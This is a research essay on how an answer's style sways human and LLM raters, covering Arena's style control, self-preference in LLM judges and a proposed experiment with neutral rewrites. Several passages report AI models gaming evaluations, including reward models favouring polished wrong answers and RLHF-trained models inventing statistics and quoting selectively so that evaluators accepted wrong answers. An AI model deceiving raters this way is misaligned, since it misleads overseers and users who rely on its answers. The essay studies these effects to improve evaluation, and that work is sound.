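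A rewriting rule can change how an answer comes across even when it keeps every claim. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, asked eight models to reply in one of 13 styles, such as friendly or impartial, while keeping the length about the same. Another model then compared each reply with an unstyled one on all 13 styles. If asking for one style had no effect on another, the styled reply should have won about half of these comparisons. In 59.1% of the pairings of two different styles, its share of wins differed from 50% by at least 10 percentage points. For example, friendly replies tended to seem less professional, while replies from two of the models seemed more professional when the models were asked to be impartial. A rule that asks for impartial language could therefore make a weak answer seem somewhat more authoritative.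 However, the models were writing new replies rather than rewriting old ones, and applying the same rule to both answers should cancel some of the effect.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Software often checks a rewrite by measuring how similar it is to the original. That works badly when the style is supposed to change, as Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) showed in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* with a set of 500 rewrites. They rewrote each original sentence in two ways. One version changed the style a lot but kept the content. The other stayed closer to the original wording but contained a planted error, such as changing the Brazilian president to the Brazilian first lady. People then rated how well each version kept the content.

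| Automatic check | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| BLEU (overlap of words and phrases) | −0.17 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning, word by word) | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (a model trained to score similarity) | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style change to expect | 0.82 |

BERTScore had averaged 0.69 on older datasets, probably because the good rewrites in them happened to stay close to the original. The low scores are partly due to the test's design, since Pauli and colleagues built it so that closeness to the original would be misleading. But neutral rewriting poses a similar problem, because a good rewrite of an effusive answer should look quite different from the original.

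The 0.82 is encouraging, but a check that detects a swapped president may still miss a change from "may" to "is". Belem and colleagues found that older classifiers for scoring certainty didn't reliably detect such shifts, so a developer should have a model compare the certainty of the two texts directly. The choice of model also matters. When Kochelka and colleagues tested LLM judges against human ratings they had set aside, one judge reached an agreement of 0.71 and another only 0.35. The penalty for false facts also looked more than three times as large with the weaker judge. A developer should test a checker on rewrites that people have marked by hand before relying on it.

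Even a good checker lets some damage through. Suppose 10% of rewrites lose or add something important, and the checker catches 80% of those but also rejects 5% of the undamaged ones. About 2.3% of the rewrites that pass are still damaged, so about 4.5% of the pairs that reach raters contain at least one damaged answer. The developer also has to redo or drop about 23% of all pairs.

### The difference from a screen

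An orchestra's screen and a nameless résumé can't cause this kind of damage, because they don't change the work being judged. Rewriting an answer is more like having a second violinist play the candidate's notes behind the screen in a standard manner. The jury would learn something about the candidate's choices but would also hear the second violinist's mistakes. Some writing, such as a poem or a condolence letter, can't be judged at all without its style.

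Screens and rewriting also fail differently. When a juror recognizes a player through the screen, the player loses anonymity, but the jury still hears the performance unchanged. The orchestra can find out how often this happens by asking jurors to guess who is playing. Raters who see only the rewritten answers can't tell that one has lost a warning or gained a correct date, so the developer has to check the rewrites against the originals. Rewriting may not even hide the source, since a classifier could still usually identify which chatbot had written an answer after another model paraphrased it.

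## What happens to judgments of model answers when style is removed or controlled for

A search found no experiment in which people compared model answers with neutral rewrites of them, or chose between two answers both before and after a neutral rewrite. Such studies may exist, but without them the evidence on neutral rewriting is indirect. The closest experiment with people made answers more tactful rather than plainer.

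### Rewritten replies with the same verdict

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post came with a reply saying the poster was in the wrong. People wrote half of the replies and language models wrote the other half. A model then rewrote each reply to acknowledge the poster's point of view and soften its claims, but kept the verdict. Two hundred participants each compared five pairs of originals and rewrites.

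On a seven-point scale, participants rated the rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals. The rewrites of model replies gained only 0.13 points, with a 95% range from 0.02 to 0.24. Average length barely changed, so it doesn't explain the gain. The gain also didn't require sympathy for the author. When participants agreed that the author was in the wrong, which was about 62% of the time, they rated the rewritten human replies 1.66 points higher, which implies a gain of roughly 1.2 points the rest of the time.

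The large effect for human replies probably isn't all due to tact. Many of the originals were blunt, and Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may also have been more fluent. The result for model replies is closer to a developer's situation, and it suggests that more tact adds little to an answer that already has plenty. A neutral rewrite would instead remove tact. An answer could lose more than 0.13 points this way, since participants preferred the tactful rewrite more strongly when the original had less tact. If both answers lost the same amount, the choice between them might not change, but a model that was popular because of its tact would lose more than its rival.

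Restyling finished answers looks safer than asking both models to answer in the same style from the start. When Isley and colleagues told two models to be more receptive, both also became more lenient toward the person asking. The models became more receptive without becoming more lenient when they first wrote an answer and then revised its style. An instruction to write plainly might not have the same side effect.

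In *LLUMI* (2026), people preferred model-revised Reddit comments about mental health to the originals in 355 of 424 comparisons. The researchers were trying to improve the comments, so this result shows even less about the effect of style alone.

### How Arena adjusts its rankings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website where users put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, so it already masks the models' identities. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it also discards votes from conversations where the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, and these votes make up less than 4% of the total.

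In 2024 the site introduced "style control" to adjust for presentation as well. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, gives the method, which amounts to:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's strength. The four z terms measure how much the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ is the weight of one of these features. Without the style terms, this is the rule reward models use. A regression on all the votes estimates the strengths and weights together.

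The length term starts from a proportional difference:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) give a value of about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the weights are comparable.

In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If these weights are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win about 56% of the time, and one with a standard deviation more lists would win about 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

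The adjustment moved some models a long way. The table shows overall ranks in August 2024, when many models were tied.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

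Four models that had tied for sixth place ended up between fourth and eighteenth. Formatting changed some ranks more than length did, even though its weights were smaller. Adjusting for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, while adjusting for length alone raised it two. A feature affects a model's rank only if the model differs from its rivals in how much it uses that feature, and models may have differed more consistently in formatting than in length.

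These models are old, but the method is still in use. Arena's *FAQ* describes style control as an extension of its ranking formula. In August 2025, Arena returned to the unadjusted formula for answers based on web search because style affected those votes differently. This exception implies that it adjusts other rankings by default.

In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for contests that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. In these contests the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The company advantage may arise because users like a familiar style, or because a model is better at continuing a conversation that its own company's model began.

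### What a correction after the vote leaves out

Arena's users vote on the answers as the models wrote them, and the regression then removes the average effect of style from the models' scores. Suppose 100 users compare a long answer with a short one. Forty pick the longer one without checking the content. The other 60 check the content, and 36 of them prefer the short answer, so the long answer wins by 64 votes to 36.

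With enough votes from other contests, the regression can estimate how much length helps and lower the long-winded model's score, which can improve a leaderboard. But it leaves the 100 votes unchanged and has no data on what the 40 users would have chosen if length and layout had been the same. If they had checked as carefully as the others, the short answer would have won 60 to 40. If they had picked at random, it would have won 56 to 44. They might also have relied on a remaining cue, such as which answer came first.

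The estimated effect of length may also be wrong. The regression separates a model's style from its strength by using how the model's style varies from one answer to the next, much as Goldin and Rouse compared musicians with themselves. If a model does better against the same rival when its answers are longer than usual, the regression attributes the improvement to length. But a model may write more when it has more useful things to say, and then the regression counts part of the answer's quality as style. LMSYS makes a similar point about answers that show their reasoning, which can be both longer and better, and calls its analysis observational.

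A neutral rewrite that kept all the content would avoid this problem, because the rater could judge whether the longer answer's extra reasoning helped. But that answer would probably still be longer after the rewrite, whereas style control can adjust for length without cutting anything.

### Tone, length and confidence

A neutral tone seems to be a disadvantage on Arena. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emojis and tone, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, and that very positive answers beat them 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

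Adjusting for tone and emojis as well as format lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style. Arena described the Maverick version as a model customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

*HumT DumT* (2025) seems to conflict with this. Across several large sets of human preferences, the answers people chose sounded less human-like on average, and were less warm and more socially distant. The difference was small, about 4% in one dataset, and held within every topic, though people preferred more human-like greetings. An answer can be upbeat without sounding human, so both findings could be right. Both are observational, so happier or more formal answers may also differ in content.

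People can prefer an answer even when it seems less human. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%.

The evidence on length and confidence is also indirect. Yang and colleagues didn't show the lawyers in their study the same document at two lengths. Rathi and colleagues measured whether people relied on confident answers, not whether they preferred them, and someone who relies on a confident answer might still rate a cautious one higher.

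### Two changed words and a paraphrase

Researchers have come closer to neutralization in experiments with LLM judges, where they changed the style of an answer before the judge saw it. Most of these experiments concern self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own answers. A judge may recognize its own writing, so the changes were meant to hide which model wrote an answer.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and explain their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, with access to the passage. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. They were most interested in pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong,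 because preferring that answer would be a mistake.

Another model then replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. The researchers repeated the test with four more judges, and all five became more likely to choose the rival's correct answer.

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong, before and after | Recognized its own answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
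| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Damage to the judge's own answer can't explain most of the swap's effect, because the same altered answers changed verdicts much less when a judge had written neither answer. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges had become less able to recognize their own work. That explanation fits the larger models in the main experiment, but it fits Mistral Small less well, since that model hardly ever identified its own answers when asked, yet gained the most from the swap. A judge may favor familiar wording even when it can't identify who wrote it.

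Self-preference is also sometimes correct. DeepSeek-V3 gave the better answer in 66% of its comparisons with other models, so it was often right to prefer its own. After the word swap, its overall accuracy fell by 2.8%, while the weaker Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 5.4%. Accuracy improved for six of the nine judges.

The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style entirely by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge's own. But the judges recognized their own answers more often after this change, and were more likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong.

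Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief. Once the two answers sound alike, the judge picks the one it agrees with, which is usually the one it wrote. This explains why self-preference survived the paraphrase, but it less easily explains why self-preference increased, since the judge already agreed with its own answer before the paraphrase. Perhaps the rival answer was originally well argued and the paraphrase weakened its argument. A judge might paraphrase an argument less well when it disagrees with it, and the quality checks that Mahbub and Feng describe mainly concern the word swap.

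To test whether style or belief mattered more, Mahbub and Feng had the judge write an explanation for the rival's correct choice and the rival write one for the judge's wrong choice. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, now explained in their own words, while the two weaker ones became less likely to. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger models favor their own style even over their own opinion. But a stronger model may also write a better explanation, which would have the same effect.

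The paraphrase is a poor test of output neutralization because it changed only the rival's answer and gave it the judge's own style instead of a neutral one. Mahbub and Feng note that they didn't explore changing both answers.

### Restyling both answers

*Beyond the Surface* fills part of that gap. A third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous" rather than plain. The researchers measured self-preference by taking the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracting the win rate a panel of other models gave those answers, in percentage points.

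| Judge | Style | Original answers | Both restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |

Self-preference fell in all four cases but didn't disappear. Over 500 questions, the change amounts to about four verdicts for the larger Qwen model, which could easily be chance, and nearly 60 for the smaller Llama model. The panel is also only a rough standard, since it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 test questions.

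The two studies probably disagree partly because they gave the models different tasks. *Beyond the Surface* used open-ended requests, where two answers can differ without contradicting each other. In the reading test, one answer was right and the other wrong, so the judge nearly always had an opinion about which was right and could choose on that basis. If that is the reason, a common style would help least on factual questions, where developers most want raters to ignore style.

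### How much self-preference there was to remove

A model that couldn't answer a question correctly may also be unable to judge which answer is right, no matter who wrote each one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, it couldn't have been favoring itself.

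Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, including the two above, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. On the reading test, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30% and other models' wrong answers about 36%. Llama 3.1 8B also favored other models' mistakes over its own. Of the three judges tested, only Llama 4 Scout still showed self-preference, at 6.5 points, down from 35.3.

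This shows that most of the errors restyling was supposed to prevent had little to do with the judge recognizing itself, though restyling may still have an effect. The result also supports part of the shared-belief account, since Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge. A judge that has misread a passage seems to accept the same misreading from another model.

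### What applies to human raters

Human raters usually wrote neither answer, so they have no work of their own to favor. They also seem far less sensitive than LLM judges to small changes in wording. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after their word swap, to check that the swap hadn't damaged the answers. In 2,500 judgments, they showed no detectable preference, although the same kind of change had affected the models' verdicts. The size of a style effect in an LLM judge is therefore a poor guide to its size in people. People do respond to larger changes, as the experiment with Reddit replies showed.

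The effect of shared belief is more likely to carry over. A rater who has always heard that cranberry juice cures bladder infections may choose the answer that says so, even after a rewriter removes "Absolutely!" and the bold type. Unlike a judge that sees only the two answers, the rater could look up the claim. But the models in the reading test had the passage and still often endorsed their own mistakes.

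In the w, h, c model, own-check accuracy, c, depends partly on the rater's beliefs. Suppose most raters share a misconception about a topic, so their own check finds the right answer only 30% of the time. If presentation decides 40% of their choices and favors the right answer half the time, they are right 38% of the time overall. If presentation is removed and they rely only on their own check, that falls to 30%. Hiring more raters with the same misconception wouldn't help.

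## An experiment to test neutral rewriting with human raters

The experiment proposed here would show people the same pairs of answers with and without a neutral rewrite and count how often they pick the correct answer. Nobody has run it, but most of its parts have precedents in studies of reviewers, language models or patients.

### Questions and answers

The experiment uses 240 questions with known answers, on practical subjects such as health, law and home repairs. The researchers have two chatbots answer each question several times, telling them to write some answers confidently and at length, with headings and bold type, and others plainly. For each question, the researchers then choose a correct answer and a wrong one that come from different chatbots and are in different styles.

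For half the questions, picked at random in advance, the wrong answer is the polished one. Each chatbot supplies the correct answer equally often, so recognizing the chatbot doesn't help a rater pick the correct answer.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to test reward models. It presented correct and wrong answers in three styles, from a short summary to a long formatted answer, and paired every style of correct answer with every style of wrong answer. When the wrong answer was better presented, a leading reward model at the time picked the correct one in only 46.6% of cases, slightly worse than guessing.

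For chat questions, Liu and colleagues had a model insert factual errors into good answers. For math and code, they sampled answers until they had one right and one wrong. Sampling suits this experiment better, because models' real mistakes often come with arguments supporting them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, models invented statistics and quoted passages selectively. Usable pairs may be scarce, though, since fewer than 200 of the 519 chat questions in *RM-Bench* passed human checks. At that rate, the researchers would need to start with about 700 questions.

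A pilot should remove questions that nearly everyone or nearly nobody gets right, because they leave too little room for a difference to show. The planted errors in Okike's study had this problem.

### Four versions of every pair

| Arm | What raters see | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Both answers as the chatbots wrote them | Nothing |
| Format-stripped | The same words without headings, bold type or bullets | Layout |
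| Neutral | Both answers in one plain style | Presentation, plus any accidental changes |
| Rewritten but styled | Both answers reworded, with tone, length and layout kept | Wording, plus any accidental changes |

Each rater is randomly assigned to one arm and judges 20 pairs. Every arm includes all 240 questions, much as some conferences had every submission reviewed both with and without names. The experiment would need fewer raters if each one judged in several arms, as in the audition research that compared musicians with themselves, but a rater who has seen neutral answers may read polished ones differently afterwards.

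A single model that wrote none of the answers rewrites them for both the third and fourth arms. The fourth arm separates the effect of removing style from the other effects of rewriting. Suppose raters are right 57% of the time with the originals and 61% with the neutral versions. If they score 53% in the fourth arm, rewriting lowered accuracy by 4 points and removing style raised it by 8, so a more careful rewriter might recover the loss. If they score 61% in the fourth arm, the whole gain came from the rewriter tidying the text.

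The second case is quite possible. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that readers tended to prefer scientific texts after a language model had improved them, especially for clarity. Clearer writing might also make a mistake easier to spot.

The closest precedent for this arm comes from Reber and colleagues, who compared rewrites with rewrites of rewrites. When they changed an answer's sentiment and then changed it back, the rewards did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriter must have altered something else. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar control for source labels. A label that did not name a source still shifted one model's probability of choosing a given summary by 4.7 percentage points, so the researchers compared named sources within the same label format.

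The control works only if both kinds of rewriting accidentally change the content to about the same extent. A rewriter aiming for a plain style may drop more hedges than one told to keep the tone. Reber's method also assumes that accidental changes affect the score equally in every style. That assumption could fail here if raters notice a missing warning more easily in plain prose. The researchers should therefore check both sets of rewrites against the originals, claim by claim, and report how often each set lost or added content.

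### What to record

The main measure is how often raters pick the correct answer. Raters earn a bonus for each correct choice, as in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where evaluators of question-answering earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Those evaluators had three minutes per question and used all of it, so their times could not be used to tell whether some answers took longer to check. A ten-minute limit would probably be long enough for any difference in checking time to appear.

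Raters also mark the sentence they think is wrong, because a correct choice can be a lucky guess. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a trial in which 210 reviewers each read one of two versions of a manuscript that differed only in whether the main finding was positive. Reviewers detected more errors in the version that reported no difference. A neutral rewrite might likewise change how closely raters check an answer.

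As with masked reviewers, agreement between raters can fall while accuracy rises. In the earlier example, raters follow presentation 40% of the time and are otherwise right 65% of the time. When they rate the original answers, they are right 79% of the time if the correct answer is the polished one and 39% if it isn't. If all questions are equally hard, two raters then choose the same answer about 60% of the time. When differences in presentation are removed, raters are right 65% of the time in both cases, and agreement drops to about 55%.

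The researchers should report agreement between raters as a plain percentage and with both Gwet's AC1 and Krippendorff's alpha, which allow for chance differently. On one set of judgments, Li and colleagues got 0.303 with AC1 but 0.103 with alpha. They attribute the gap to raters having preferred the same system on nearly every item.

A few days before the experiment, raters answer the questions themselves without seeing any model's answer. Experimenters can then check whether raters fall back on what they already believed. Isley and colleagues similarly recorded people's own view of each conflict before showing them the replies.

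### Asking raters to guess

After all 20 judgments, each rater sees five of the pairs again and guesses which chatbot wrote which answer and which answer was originally more polished. Asking earlier would draw attention to the cues the experiment is meant to remove, and even a question after each judgment could affect the next one. Le Goues and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers might not have thought about authorship if nobody had asked.

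The drawback is that a rater's verdict may influence the guess. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned women in two fertility trials to guess early or at the end whether they had received the real procedure or a sham. Among those who guessed at the end, all nine women who had become pregnant after the real procedure guessed correctly, but five of the eight who had become pregnant after the sham thought it was real. Early and late guesses differed little overall. Raters in the rewriting experiment never learn whether they were right, but they may attribute an answer they liked to the chatbot they like. Since each chatbot is the right guess equally often, that habit alone shouldn't make their guesses look accurate.

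Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, offer a suitable score:

index = P(guess A when it is A) − P(guess A when it is B)

If raters say that chatbot A wrote the left-hand answer 70% of the time when it did and 45% of the time when it didn't, the index is 0.25. Guessing at random gives 0. Petroff and colleagues advise against a "don't know" option because people use it so differently. In their trial, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another. With 300 guesses per arm, the index would be accurate to within about 0.11.

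### How many raters

The calculation assumes that raters are right 57% of the time with the originals and 65% with the neutral versions. The first figure matches the accuracy of evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* before the model's training. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for comparing two percentages:

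n per arm = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, z₂ is 0.84.

1. The first term is (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84.
2. The second is 0.57 × 0.43 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4726.
3. The squared difference is 0.08² = 0.0064.
4. So n = 7.84 × 0.4726 / 0.0064, or about 580 independent judgments per arm.

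Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because some raters are more careful than others. With 20 judgments per rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the researchers must multiply the number by:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

That gives about 1,130 judgments per arm, or 57 raters. Rounding up to 60 raters gives 1,200 judgments per arm, five for each question, and 240 raters in all. Only 24 of the 32 people who began Li's study completed it, so the researchers should recruit about 320.

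These numbers are probably the minimum. Nobody knows the within-rater correlation for this task, and if it were 0.10, each arm would need about 85 raters. The expected gain may also be too high. The 57% in the earlier example assumed that the polished answer was correct 45% of the time, but here it is correct half the time, which raises the prediction to 59%. Detecting a rise from 59% to 65% would take about 2,000 judgments, or 100 raters, per arm. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter, so a developer who would act on a 6-point gain should pay for the larger study.

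The number of questions also matters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions researchers could have asked. If the benefit of neutral rewriting varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, 1,200 judgments per arm would give about 78% power with 240 questions but only 63% with 50. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends an analysis that accounts for differences among raters and among items, and warns that a common human evaluation design, with three raters and 100 items, can reliably detect only large effects.

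The researchers should calculate power for the exact test they will run. Nakamura and colleagues first planned a simple comparison of two groups, with 94% power. They later switched to testing whether redaction affected Black and white applicants differently, which gave them only 80% power to detect an effect of the same size.

### Results to interpret in advance

Before recruiting raters, the researchers publish their analysis plan and how they will interpret each possible result. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a template covering the number of raters, their expertise and the power calculation.

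| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Neutral beats both the originals and the styled rewrites | Counts for neutralization |
| Neutral beats the styled rewrites but not the originals | Removing style helps, but the rewriter's damage cancels the gain |
| Neutral and styled rewrites do equally well, and both beat the originals | Rewriting helps, but removing style doesn't |
| Neutral does no better than the originals or the styled rewrites, and the 95% ranges rule out an 8-point gain | Counts against neutralization |
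| Format-stripped does as well as neutral, and both beat the originals | A simple script may be enough |
| Polish no longer predicts choices, accuracy doesn't rise, and another cue predicts choices better | Raters have moved to another cue |

Any other result is inconclusive. The first result requires neutral to win two comparisons, so the chance of getting it is below 80% even if both effects are real.

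To find out whether polish still sways raters, the researchers take raters' accuracy when the correct answer was the polished one and subtract their accuracy when the wrong answer was. This gap is the cue weight. It is 79 − 39 = 40 points in the example above and should be close to zero in the neutral arm. The researchers also calculate the same kind of gap for length, position on the screen, chatbot and the rater's earlier belief. If the gap for length is 5 points with the styled rewrites and 25 with the neutral ones, raters have probably started to choose the longer answer. Because polished answers also tend to be longer, a regression should estimate all the gaps together.

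If raters rely more on their earlier beliefs, the result is harder to interpret, because knowing the subject is part of checking an answer. It counts as a move to another cue only if accuracy doesn't improve. Roughly that happened when the LLM judges tested by Mahbub and Feng paraphrased a rival's answer.

Even after a good result, a developer would not know whether to neutralize a particular model's answers. That depends on how often the model's polished answers are correct, and the experiment fixes that rate at 50%.

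### Training on each arm's labels

In the second stage, the researchers train a reward model on the raters' choices in each arm and then use it to train a language model. The 240 questions are too few for this, so new raters label several thousand more pairs in each of the four versions. The researchers train every reward model on the original answers, whichever version the raters saw. The four reward models then differ only in their labels, and their training text looks like the answers they will later score.

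Better labels can still teach a model to favor polish. Suppose the polished answer is correct in 60% of the training pairs. Raters who ignore polish and are right 65% of the time will choose the polished answer in 53% of pairs (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35). Under the usual rule linking scores to choices, a reward model that learned nothing else would give polish a bonus of about 0.12. If raters instead saw the originals, chose the polished answer for its polish in 40% of judgments and judged as before in the rest, they would choose it 72% of the time, for a bonus of about 0.93. Neutral rewriting would remove most of the bonus in this example, but the remainder could still push the language model toward polish during training.

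The researchers first test the reward models on *RM-Bench*. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on length or formatting scores well when the correct answer is better presented and poorly when the wrong answer is. The researchers then test the trained language models on new questions with known answers, and new evaluators judge the answers in their ordinary style. Neutralization passes this stage if the model trained on labels from neutralized answers gives more correct answers than the model trained on labels from the originals, and its wrong answers are no more convincing.

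The unit of analysis is the training run, so one model per arm is a sample of one, however many questions it answers. The researchers should therefore repeat the training at least a few times with different random seeds. A small model would keep the cost down, though the results might not hold for larger ones.

Evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, partly because the model invented evidence. A faithful neutral rewrite would keep that evidence. If raters in the neutral arm favor whichever answer cites more figures, training on their choices could teach a model to invent more figures.
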